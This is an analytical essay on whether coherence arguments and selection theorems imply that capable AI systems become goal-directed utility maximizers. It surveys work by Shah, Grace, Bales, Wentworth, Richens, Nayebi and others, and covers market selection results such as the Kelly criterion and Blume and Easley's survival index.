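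*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that coherence is still linked to goals, because a system worth modeling as a maximizer will also seem goal-directed to an observer. This is plausible, since a model worth using has to be simpler than a list of everything the system does. But the convergence claim also requires that a useful maximizer model exist for nearly every highly capable system.

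### Coherence as a weaker observer sees it

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry is more cautious than the argument Shah attacks. In it, he predicts only that strongly optimized agents will *appear* coherent to less capable observers. Similarly, a chess grandmaster makes mistakes, but a beginner watching can't predict where the next one will come, because he would have to know a better move.

Coherence in this sense depends on the observer as well as the system. A system might lose a little money in trades too complicated for any human to follow, and would then look coherent to humans but exploitable to a stronger rival. Weaker observers can also run a thousand copies of a frozen model and ask each the same question in different words. Since each copy sees only one version, the observers may find a contradiction that no single copy could have detected. Yudkowsky's argument then depends on the developers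 also noticing the flaw and training it away.

Even if the prediction holds, systems that fit it can work differently inside. A chess program that looks up moves in a perfect table of endgames and one that searches ahead can play the same moves. A committee whose members have bargained away their vetoes can make the same choices as an individual. The internal differences affect behavior when circumstances change, for instance when the position isn't in the table or the committee's members quarrel.

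People can also fail to find any inconsistency in a system's behavior without knowing its utility function. A chess beginner can't find mistakes in a grandmaster's moves, but he can't predict them either. He can predict that the grandmaster will win, but only because he already knows the aim of chess. He would have to discover an unfamiliar system's aim some other way, so a system can appear coherent to people without being sharply defined in any way they can use.

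### A force toward goals

Grace agrees with Shah that any behaviour could come from a coherent agent, but she thinks the important question is which behaviours become more likely. She also argues that a system's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an outsider can invent a utility function for it.

She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other have their way. The cars look the same from outside. But the couple who disagree have a reason to reach an agreement and drive off, so the cars will probably behave differently later.

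Her example of an AI system is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It accepts a $5-a-week membership, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes, when the $5 one would have been enough. The assistant might have wanted this sequence. But if it only wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently at each step, it is wasting money it cares about. The assistant, its makers and its users all have a reason to change how it chooses.

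Grace guesses that such changes usually leave a system close to where it started. A creature that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated goal, such as riding dolphins, or a desire for one exact sequence of trades. It then stops undoing its own work, so it pushes the world more forcefully in one direction. On this view, such changes rarely produce anything like the twitching robot, though a designer could build one deliberately. In her essay for AI Impacts, Grace also reconstructs the argument that Shah attacks, and even its conclusion is that advanced AI will be coherent only roughly, to the point where becoming more so "isn't worth the cost".

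If Grace is right, the force she describes would make each system's choices more orderly without making different systems alike. The creature might settle on eleven blue balls or fourteen, depending on how it resolves its conflicts, and a different creature might care about something else. An observer would still need to know where a system started to predict what it will end up wanting.

She is also cautious about how strong this pressure is. Humans still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, though she notes that computers have quickly done things that took humans that long, and that hypocrisy may have been socially useful. A system with no real preferences may face no such pressure internally, but its owner's preferences can have a similar effect. Suppose the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and his AI buys one for $15 because it values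 red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI is consistent, but together they have wasted money, so the owner has a reason to change the AI.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objects in the discussion of Grace's essay that nobody knows what it means for a real system to have the internal preferences her argument requires. He compares utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. People also die if they suffer enough damage, but an engineer who tried to maximize an artificial liver's health points would learn nothing about how livers work. Daniel Kokotajlo replies that showing that good triage requires something like health points would be a real advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo grants that such a number could help doctors decide whom to treat first, much as utilities help economists. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that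 utilities might predict a system's choices without describing its structure. But Grace's argument requires a description of the structure, because it depends on which preferences are really in conflict.

Shah and Grace agree on most of this. Some force probably turns systems that weakly have goals, meaning they are driven toward something at least some of the time, into systems that pursue outcomes consistently. It probably doesn't act on systems with no goals, and neither knows how strong it is in between. Shah still doubts that being intelligent leads a system to weakly have goals. He finds it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, built to answer questions, wouldn't care about anything. AI Impacts accordingly claims some pressure toward coherence only for systems that are already slightly goal-directed.

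### Bales on the three premises

The philosopher Adam Bales breaks the argument from exploitation into three premises: agents that violate any of the four axioms are exploitable, advanced AI won't be exploitable, and knowing that an AI acts like a utility maximizer helps us predict its behavior. He rejects all three, but tries to defend part of each.

Bales considers continuity the weak point in the exploitability premise, because an agent can violate it without facing a sure loss, as the person who puts lives before money does. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one. An AI that saw infinite disvalue in the suffering of infinitely many people would behave this way, but it wouldn't be easy to exploit, because a swindler who promised it infinite value for £100 would have to persuade it that this was the best use of the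 money. Bales thinks one could reasonably keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works, at least for modelling how an AI behaves.

Bales begins his case against the premise that AI will avoid exploitation with company boards, which survive in highly competitive markets even though most decide by majority vote. Majority voting can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Bales calls this kind of evidence only suggestive. If boards rarely meet such cycles, as a defender of the premise could reply, that supports Bales's case, because competitors then have little to exploit.

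For the same reason, he argues, immunity to money pumps protects an AI less than it seems to. Someone who wants to pump an AI has to know its preferences and control the goods it would trade for. Anyone with that much power can probably cheat it in some other way, such as by lying or threatening force, which work even on people with perfectly consistent preferences.

Making a system consistent also takes effort that could have gone into improving, say, its understanding of financial markets. A stranger problem arises if an AI with circular preferences designs its own successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C instead, it will pay to replace C with A, which its designer considers worse. An incoherent AI may therefore have reasons not to build a coherent one, provided it cares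 about outcomes regardless of who brings them about.

The premise about prediction fails because, as Shah argues, we can fit any behaviour if we are free to choose the utilities. Bales adds that fixing the utilities isn't enough if the probabilities remain free. An observer who thinks a man wants to stay dry can explain why he left his umbrella at home by supposing that he was certain it wouldn't rain. One could assume that advanced AI will have accurate beliefs and fairly simple goals, but most of the predictive power would then come from those assumptions. On Bales's account, optimization will still push AI toward approximating a utility maximizer, most of all in situations it often meets and in those where somebody is likely to exploit it.

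### The cost of consistency

Consistency also takes computation. Suppose a system gives a 60% probability to "the bridge is closed" and 60% to "either the bridge is open or the ferry is running". The probability that the ferry is running must then be between 20% and 60%, which one can check by listing the four combinations of bridge and ferry. Ten yes-or-no statements have 1,024 combinations, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If a machine checks consistency by listing every combination, doubling its speed lets it handle only one more statement in the same time. Shortcuts exist for many special cases, but the general problem of checking whether such probabilities are consistent is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe can't be solved quickly.

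Bales points out that a system can reduce the computation needed by describing the world coarsely or by approximating, but then it is no longer clear that the best system will be consistent. In the 1990s, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging programs by *bounded optimality*, a standard that takes the machine into account. Let L(M) be the set of programs that a machine M can run, and V(p, M, E) the average performance of program p on that machine in an environment E. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in L(M) has a higher V. Computing time lowers V whenever delay does harm, as in Russell and Subramanian's example of a mail-sorting facility.

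An invented route planner shows how an inconsistent program can win. Its designer wants to save drivers time and counts awkward turns as lost time. Travel times are available at once, but looking up the turns takes 2 seconds. The planner compares routes in pairs. If their times differ by more than two minutes, it picks the quicker; otherwise it looks up the turns and picks the route with fewer. Now take three routes:

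- A: 20 minutes, 9 turns
- B: 21.5 minutes, 5 turns
- C: 23 minutes, 2 turns

When two routes take about the same time, the planner chooses between them by their turns, so it prefers B to A and C to B. But it prefers A to C, because A is three minutes quicker. Its preferences are circular, and its final choice depends on the order in which it compares the routes.

Suppose this happens on one trip in 200 and then costs the driver 60 seconds, or 0.3 seconds per trip on average. The planner looks up turns on one trip in four, which costs another 0.5 seconds per trip. The designer could make it consistent by looking up the turns every time and giving each route a single score, at a cost of 2 seconds per trip. Or she could ignore turns altogether, which is also consistent but costs drivers, say, 5 seconds per trip. The total losses, in seconds per trip, are:

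| Program | Ordinary use | Look-ups ten times faster | Cycles on one trip in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rule (inconsistent) | 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Single score | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Travel time only | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In ordinary use, replacing the pairwise rule with a single score saves 0.3 seconds but adds 1.5 seconds of look-ups. The single score would save time overall if look-ups were ten times faster, or if someone, perhaps a café owner who wants more traffic, made cycles appear on one trip in 20. So more computing power and more exploitation can both favour consistency, as defenders of the convergence claim would expect. But a more capable planner might also consider more routes and more features of each, which would increase the look-up time again. Which effect is larger depends on the task.

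A defender could adopt bounded optimality as the crisp class and say that strong optimization produces the best program for each machine. Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser version, in which a program need only match the best one on sufficiently hard problems when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor. Both definitions are precise, but predicting what a bounded-optimal program does requires knowing the machine and the environment. Here a change in look-up speed alone changed which program was best. The definitions also don't require a program to pursue the designer's goal, or to represent it anywhere.

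Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer take a different approach in their theory of *bounded inductive rationality*. Ordinary decision theory assumes that agents know every logical truth, including the trillionth digit of pi. Their theory considers an agent that faces a series of decisions and can't do all the relevant calculations. At each step it can consult hypotheses, which are quickly computable rules that recommend an option and promise a certain reward. The agent must not keep overestimating its rewards in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may ignore it only if following it doesn't yield the promised rewards.

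An agent of this kind provably learns to value lotteries at their expected reward, including bets on digits that no quick calculation can predict. If a ticket pays $1 when some remote digit of pi is even, the agent should come to value such tickets at about 50 cents, whereas a logically perfect agent would know the digit and value each ticket at either $1 or nothing. This guarantee holds only in the long run, so the agent's estimates can be inconsistent at any particular time. When several such agents play against one another, they can settle into many different patterns of behaviour, so knowing that each is rational in this sense isn't enough to predict what they will do.

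## What selection theorems show about a capable agent's insides

Coherence theorems are about a system's choices, and systems that work differently inside can make the same choices. John Wentworth (who posts online as johnswentworth) proposed in 2021 that researchers also look for theorems about a system's insides. He asks what the parts of an agent are, what passes between those parts and the world, and how the parts correspond to a physical brain or computer. A *selection theorem* partly answers these questions for the agents that natural selection, machine-learning training or the pursuit of profit favours across a broad class of environments.

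A selection theorem doesn't have to mention selection. It can show that every system without some feature does worse than some system that has it. A process that keeps the best performers will then tend to produce the feature, provided it can find the better systems. Wentworth counts the coherence theorems as early examples, along with the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximizes long-run growth. But he wants theorems that go beyond behaviour, and suggests starting from observations such as the fact that organisms fixed to one spot don't usually develop brains.

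### The good regulator theorem

The best-known older result about an agent's insides comes from early control theory and cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that anything that controls a system as well and as simply as possible must have the same structure as the system.

A heating controller illustrates Conant and Ashby's theorem. The controller sees whether the weather is mild or cold and picks a heater setting, and the weather and the setting together determine the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby call a controller good if it keeps the entropy of the outcome low, meaning that the temperature varies as little as possible. Suppose that in cold weather the high setting brings the room to 21 degrees and the low setting to 19. A controller that alternates between them would reduce the variation by always using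 the setting whose temperature occurs more often overall. The best controller therefore produces a single temperature for each kind of weather. If two settings give the same temperature, choosing between them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest of the best controllers always responds to the same weather with the same setting. Conant and Ashby call this fixed response a model of the weather.

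The theorem proves much less than the title suggests. The proof assumes that the controller sees the system's state perfectly, so the controller never has to infer anything. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that a device that copies its input to its output would count as a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the controller's response could even be the same in every state. The theorem also doesn't involve a goal in the ordinary sense, because holding the room at 5 degrees produces as little spread in temperature as holding it at 20.

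Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated organisms and simple robots, have produced many apparent counterexamples, systems that do their tasks without an evident model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) accommodates these systems by changing what counts as having a model. Its theorem covers any system that, from a suitable starting point, stays within some "good" set of states forever. An observer can always assign beliefs about the environment to such a system's internal states so that the beliefs change consistently as new inputs arrive. The observer picks the good set, and different observers may assign different beliefs to the same system. The beliefs may also be trivial. For instance, an observer could assign a device with only one internal state the unchanging belief that the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A model of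 this kind doesn't make a system crisp, because it predicts nothing beyond the fact that the system regulates successfully.

Wentworth's repaired version of the theorem is more informative. Suppose a forecaster reads her instruments in the evening, writes a note, and forgets everything else. In the morning someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If the price is always 50 cents, her note only has to contain "buy" or "don't buy". But if the price could be anything between $0 and $1, the note must contain the probability of rain, because for any two different probabilities there is some price at which she should buy under one and refuse under the other. If paper is scarce, she will write only that probability, since readings that imply the same chance of rain lead to the same decisions.

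Wentworth proves that in situations like this the agent's memory must correspond exactly to the probabilities its evidence supports, though it may store them in any code. His proof requires that the agent decide optimally, receive evidence before it knows which decision it will face, and store as little as possible. The possible decisions must also vary enough that every difference in probability matters. These conditions explain why a model would be useful, which Conant and Ashby's don't. But a system with spare memory might keep the raw readings, and a system that always faces the same price doesn't need the probability.

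### Reading a world model off an agent's behaviour

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that agents that have to cope with enough variety need to represent their surroundings to behave intelligently. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that a robot can do without such a representation and just react to what it senses, because the world is its own best model.

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Suppose the temperature and the thermometer reading in a greenhouse always change together. A robot can plan its work knowing only how both respond to its actions. But if someone warms the thermometer by hand, the robot can keep doing its job well only if it knows that the reading depends on the temperature and not the other way round.

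Richens and colleagues asked instead what an agent must know to achieve many goals in an environment whose rules don't change. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees the current state in full, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent is a policy that receives a goal along with the history so far. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1 and a best achievable chance of 80%, it must succeed at least 72% of the time. They assume no axioms of rationality, so the dispute about completeness doesn't affect the result.

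The proof extracts the agent's knowledge by giving it goals that are really bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The investigator tells a robot to pull the lever 100 times and to achieve one of two results: either the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The robot must commit to one result with its first action. For k = 50 a competent robot commits to "more", and for k = 90 it commits to "at most". A perfect robot switches at k = 70, so an investigator can discover that the lever works 70% of the time from the robot's first moves alone. Repeating this for every state and action produces a full table P of transition probabilities, which Richens and colleagues call a *world model*. They prove that each entry is accurate to within

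|estimate − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For the lever, with n = 101 and δ = 0, the error is at most about 0.065. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best achievable success rate (δ = 0.9) could be off by 0.2 at the same n, but by only 0.02 at n = 10,001. Even a poor agent needs accurate knowledge for long tasks, because extreme results become very unlikely. In 10,000 pulls the door will almost never open more than 7,200 times, so an agent that bets that it will falls far short of a tenth of the best success rate.

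The bound is much looser for rare events. If a transition happens once in a thousand attempts, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0 could be wrong by more than four times the true probability. An agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step doesn't have to know any of the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover them, even partially, from such an agent's policy. The agent has to know which of two levers is more reliable, but not how reliable either is.

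The theorem also requires competence at every goal in the family. If an agent always fails at one of them, δ = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested whether this matters by training agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records made them better at longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the extraction procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. This suggests that the assumption is stronger than necessary, though the environment was very small.

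### Average performance, chance and hidden states

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the strict assumption with one that fits trained systems better. The agent only has to do well on average over a set of tests, it may choose at random, and it needn't see the whole state of the world. The proofs use bets again. Suppose one outcome has probability ½ + m and the other ½ − m, where m is the *margin*, and suppose the agent picks the less likely outcome with probability w. Then

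- its chance of winning is (1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw;
- the best achievable chance is ½ + m;
- its *regret*, the shortfall as a share of the best, is 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For a given regret, one can therefore calculate how often the agent may be betting on the wrong side. With a regret of 0.03, the results are:

| Chance of the likelier outcome | Margin m | Probability w of the wrong bet |
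|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.165 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.765 |

An agent with this small regret must nearly always recognize an 80% chance as the better bet, but it could get a 51% chance wrong three times out of four. A very capable agent may therefore still fail to make fine distinctions. A defender of the convergence claim can correctly reply that these mistakes barely reduce the agent's performance and become rarer as regret falls. But this means that the agent's internal model is precise only up to a limit, which depends on its regret and on what the tests reward.

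Averaging weakens the guarantee further, because an agent's mistakes may be concentrated in a few places. If its average regret is 0.03 and only half of the tests have a margin of 0.3 or more, it could make the wrong bet on 8% of those tests instead of 4%. For fully visible environments, Nayebi proves that the average error in the recovered transition probabilities is at most

t/√n + (average regret)/c,

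plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Here c and t depend on which margin one counts as large, and for a margin of 0.3 they are 0.75 and 2. With an average regret of 0.03 and n = 10,000, the error is then at most about 0.06. Making the tasks longer shrinks the first term, but the second can never fall below the average regret itself, because c is always less than 1. In the DeepMind bound, by contrast, long enough tasks reduce the error to zero for any fixed δ below 1. That is what the stronger assumption of competence at every goal buys.

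The model that one can recover also covers only what happens if the agent takes an action, not what would have happened on the same occasion if it had acted differently. Suppose each of two medicines cures half of all patients. An agent can know both cure rates exactly without knowing whether the two medicines would cure the same patients.

Nayebi's most original results concern agents that see only part of the world and have to rely on memory. Suppose two corridors end in identical doors. The door leads to a battery charger 80% of the time in one corridor and 20% of the time in the other. A robot that doesn't remember which corridor it came through must bet on the charger with the same probability, q, in both. It makes the worse bet with probability 1 − q in the first corridor and q in the second, and these add up to 1. The worse bet wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, which is a regret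 of 0.75 as a fraction of the best success rate. The robot's average regret over the two corridors is therefore 0.75 / 2 = 0.375, whatever q is. If its average regret over all test pairs is only 0.03, it can be confusing histories in this way in at most 8% of them. An agent that performs well must therefore remember the differences that clear-cut bets depend on.

Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to simple yes-or-no bets don't, in general, determine an agent's probabilities. Like the forecaster who always faces a price of 50 cents, the agent needs to know only which side of one half each probability is on. An investigator can learn more by asking the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with K evenly spaced chances of winning. The average squared error is then at most 2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is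 at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.03, it could be as high as 0.25, which is the difference between a 50% chance and a 75% chance. The theorem therefore applies to a wide range of agents but gives only a fairly coarse guarantee about realistically imperfect ones.

Nayebi also derives results about how memory is organized. If the tests fall into separate blocks, memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within each block. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but memory can have it without being divided into separate compartments. If the tests switch between regimes, such as safe and dangerous periods that look alike at the moment of choice, memory must track the current regime whenever the right side of a clear-cut bet depends on it. Nayebi compares such a persistent variable to an emotion.

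One of these results comes close to the convergence claim. Suppose two agents face the same tests, their regret approaches zero, and both store only the distinctions that the clear-cut bets require. Nayebi proves that their memories must then divide up histories in the same way, so that a relabelling turns one into the other. This convergence in internal structure holds whatever the agents' designs, but trained networks may not have faced the same tests and may store superfluous distinctions. The result also covers only which situations the agents tell apart, and two agents could tell apart exactly the same situations while pursuing opposite ends. Nayebi cites three other extensions of the DeepMind results, all from 2026, by Khetarpal and colleagues, Harwood and colleagues, and Cifuentes, and describes them as limited to environments or goals that the agent can observe fully.

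### Where the goals come from

In all of these theorems, the investigator supplies the goals. Richens and colleagues relate their method to planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and to inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal, so the goal is an input and can't also be a conclusion. The robot's bet that the door will open more than 50 times reveals what it has learned about the lever only if the investigator knows that the robot is trying to win. A robot trained to lose its bets might make the same choice because it had learned that the lever rarely works.

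Assuming competence at many goals makes it even harder to infer a goal of the agent's own. An agent that achieves whatever anyone asks of it is like the car's route planner, which has an excellent map and no destination. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can support good policies for any well-defined objective. Finding such a model inside a system therefore doesn't narrow down what the system will pursue. A system with a good model may need only a goal to become a formidable agent, and any user can supply one with an instruction. But that goal may last no longer than the instruction, and the theorems don't show whether training leaves a more durable one behind.

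The theorems also don't show that the agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the policy encodes the information. Suppose someone has memorized the best first move for every bet about the lever. An investigator could calculate from those moves that the lever works 70% of the time, even if the person has never thought about how often it works. To find out whether a given network contains anything like planning, researchers have to run experiments on its internal workings.

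### Behaviour, architecture and lookup tables

The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The wiki entry *Agent structure problem* calls a positive answer a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has defined its terms precisely enough to prove or refute it. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) reports a team's attempt to define them. As a working hypothesis, the team takes agent-like architecture to consist of a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of the agent's values used to choose among those results. The theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Nayebi concern only the world model.

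The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table that pairs every possible sequence of observations with an action. A well-filled table behaves exactly like a brilliant agent but contains no planner and no values. One reply is that filling in such a table takes an agent, or at least a search of the kind that agents perform. For example, programmers produced the perfect tables for chess endgames by having computers work through every position. This reply saves a version of the conjecture, but it places the architecture in the system's history rather than in the system itself. A trained network's history includes the training process, which Kenton and colleagues count as an agent, so the reply would be true of every trained network and we would learn nothing from it about what is inside one.

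Altair's team therefore tries to exclude tables by limiting their size. If a system can receive ten different observations at each step, a table covering 20 steps needs more than 10²⁰ rows, and every further step multiplies that number by about ten. A program that computes its actions doesn't grow this way. The team imagines running every policy below a certain length in a wide range of environments and discarding those that perform badly. The environments have to be varied because a policy of always following the left wall reaches the exit of every simple maze without loops. The length limit must also be high enough to allow a real agent, or no policy that performs well will remain.

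Altair would like a formula that takes a system's length, running time and performance, and gives the least amount of agent structure the system can have. Ideally, this minimum would approach the amount in a perfect agent as running time grows, performance approaches the ideal, and the permitted length shrinks toward the length of an actual agent. Such a result would come close to proving the convergence claim for internal structure. But Altair acknowledges that it isn't yet a conjecture, because the team hasn't defined the amount of agent structure. He also allows that some policies might perform perfectly in the limit without any agent structure, and would find a proof of that equally exciting.

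*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) makes progress on the narrower task of excluding tables. It calculates the smallest possible size of a table, even if the entries are stored in the most efficient code. A table with N entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, takes up at least N × log₂N bits if all the entries are different. Suppose a program gives correct outputs for 1,000 test inputs, and the outputs all differ from one another and from the inputs. A table would need at least 2,000 × log₂2,000 bits, or about 21,900. If the program is shorter than that, it can't be a table and must be exploiting some pattern in the task.

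This test is hard to apply to large neural networks. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights occupies 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so an investigator would need about 200 billion inputs with distinct outputs for the bound to rule out a table of that size. Ruling out a pure table also leaves many possibilities open. One commenter on the essay points out that a program can simplify its input by calculation and then look up the answer in a small table, and another points out that nearly all real programs mix calculation and lookup. The difference still matters for predicting what a program does with new inputs, as the essay says in reply. But a program made of many small calculations and tables, each suited to one kind of situation, would pass the size test and still be a kludge.

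*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, an essay written during a research fellowship, infers a specific feature of a policy's internal structure from its behaviour. It treats a policy as a machine with a finite number of internal states, which reads the goal and the history one symbol at a time and then outputs an action. The environment and the number of goals keep growing, so a finite lookup table eventually runs out of entries and falls back on a default action. In the long run, its total success grows no faster than that of a machine that always takes the default action. A policy whose success grows faster than that of every machine that always takes the same action therefore can't be a table. The essay proves that such a policy must contain at least two separate cycles, each a loop of internal states that lets the machine give the same response to infinitely many different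 inputs.

Such a cycle lets a machine respond to a pattern instead of memorizing cases, and most people would expect an agent to do that. But a two-state machine that only registers whether its input ends in 0 or 1 also has two such cycles. The essay's author accepts that the result is far from proving agent structure, and suggests that stronger assumptions about the environment might allow a proof that robust policies contain world models, search processes or representations of values.

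## Whether competition rewards coherent agents

A theorem about which systems perform best is relevant to real systems only if some process removes the ones that perform badly. Market competition might do this. Most economic models assume that firms maximize profit and that investors maximize expected utility with correct beliefs. Real firms and investors often don't, but since the 1950s economists have defended these assumptions by arguing that competition ruins those who violate them.

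### The market selection hypothesis

Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the economic system keeps firms that make a profit and discards those that lose money, whether the result came from reasoning or luck. Milton Friedman concluded in 1953 that economists may treat firms as profit maximizers, because firms that behave otherwise lose resources and shrink. Others applied the idea to investors. According to the *market selection hypothesis*, good forecasters take money from bad ones and come to own most of the wealth, so prices reflect their forecasts.

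In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) point out that Alchian claimed less than Friedman. A firm only has to beat its actual rivals, and Alchian compared this to a race that the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". If no firm in an industry maximizes profit, competition can't select one that does. In a simple model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, where prices never change, every firm has the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, the firms that maximize profit do grow fastest and come to dominate.

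### The Kelly criterion

A gambler who keeps reinvesting her winnings multiplies her wealth each round instead of adding to it. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. Logarithms turn the multiplications into a sum, and over many rounds the average of the terms settles near its expected value. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and a bookmaker pays even money. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of her wealth on heads each round, her expected gain in log wealth is

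g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.2. After 100 rounds, her wealth as a multiple of what she started with is:

| Fraction staked | Average over all possible results | With 60 heads and 40 tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 83 million | 0 |

Competition can ruin a perfectly coherent agent. For example, a gambler who cares only about expected money bets everything on each favorable coin flip. Her expected winnings are enormous because of the tiny chance of 100 heads in a row, but she will almost certainly go bankrupt within a few rounds. She still satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because she maximizes expected utility with utility equal to money.

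The same arithmetic applies when traders bet against each other. Suppose two traders divide all their wealth between tickets that pay $1 on heads and tickets that pay $1 on tails. Kelly's rule is then to divide it in proportion to one's beliefs. Ann correctly believes that the chance of heads is 0.6, so she spends 60% of her wealth on heads tickets. Ben believes it is 0.5 and spends half. If each starts with $100, heads tickets attract $110 of the $200, so they cost 55 cents. After heads, Ann has about $109 and Ben $91. After tails, she has $89 and he has $111. Whatever the price, heads multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Her expected gain in relative log wealth per round is

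0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020.

After 100 rounds with the expected 60 heads, she has about 7.5 times as much money as Ben. But selection here is slow. Ben is still ahead about 18% of the time after 100 rounds, and less than 0.1% of the time after 1,000.

Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* that the price in a market like this one updates exactly as a single Bayesian's belief would. The price of a heads ticket is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, and each toss shifts the weights just as Bayes' rule shifts the probabilities of rival hypotheses. The price moves from 55 cents toward 60 even though neither trader's beliefs change.

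Selection can also make prices less accurate. If Ann believed the chance of heads was 0.7, she and Ben would err in opposite directions, and if they had equal wealth, the price would be exactly right. But her error would cost her 0.023 in log wealth per round compared with a perfect forecaster, and his would cost him only 0.020, so Ben would end up with nearly all the money and the price would settle at 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that a market that selects the most accurate trader loses any benefit from opposite biases cancelling out.

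### What complete markets select

Ann and Ben follow fixed rules, whereas real traders also choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, lets traders make this choice and proves that, among equally patient traders, the accurate forecasters drive out the others. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extend this result to a broad class of economies where total resources stay within fixed bounds and markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible event at every future date.

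In the simplest version, each trader's fate depends on what Blume and Easley call a *survival index*:

ln β − D.

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the weight on the next round's consumption relative to this round's, and D measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. D is zero for Ann, whose belief is correct, and 0.020 for Ben. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. If Ann and Ben both have a discount factor of 0.95, Ben vanishes. But if Ben's is 0.97, his index is −0.0506 and Ann's is −0.0513, so Ben ends up with everything because he is more patient, despite his wrong belief, and the market misprices heads forever.

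Attitudes to risk don't appear in the index. The reason involves *marginal utility*, the value a trader places on one more unit of consumption. Traders exchange claims until nobody can gain from another exchange. At that point, if Ann and Ben are equally patient, the ratio of Ben's marginal utility to Ann's is proportional to the probability Ann gave to the actual sequence of tosses divided by the probability Ben gave it. This ratio grows without limit because Ann's belief fits the tosses better. Her marginal utility can't fall to zero, since there is only so much for her to consume. Ben's must therefore rise toward infinity, which happens only if his consumption shrinks toward zero. This is true whether he is slightly or extremely averse to risk. The proof assumes that everyone is at least somewhat averse to risk and that their marginal utility rises without limit as their consumption approaches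 zero, which excludes a gambler who stakes everything.

These results suggest that a market would sharply define only some parts of an agent. Beliefs about anything that affects wealth approach the truth, or at least the best forecast that any equally patient competitor has. Patience also affects which agents survive. But the market doesn't constrain the shape of the utility function or what the money is for. A collector of paintings and a donor to hospitals can both survive indefinitely if they are equally accurate and equally patient, so we can't tell from a trader's survival which of the two it is.

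The theorems also can't show that competition produces expected-utility maximizers, because every trader in them is one from the start. They give some support to the idea that competition rewards coherent beliefs, since according to Blume and Easley the market favours traders who learn by Bayes' rule and consider the true hypothesis possible over comparable traders who learn differently. But if traders may hold any beliefs, however inaccurate, assuming that they all maximize expected utility places no restriction on how the prices of simple claims behave over time.

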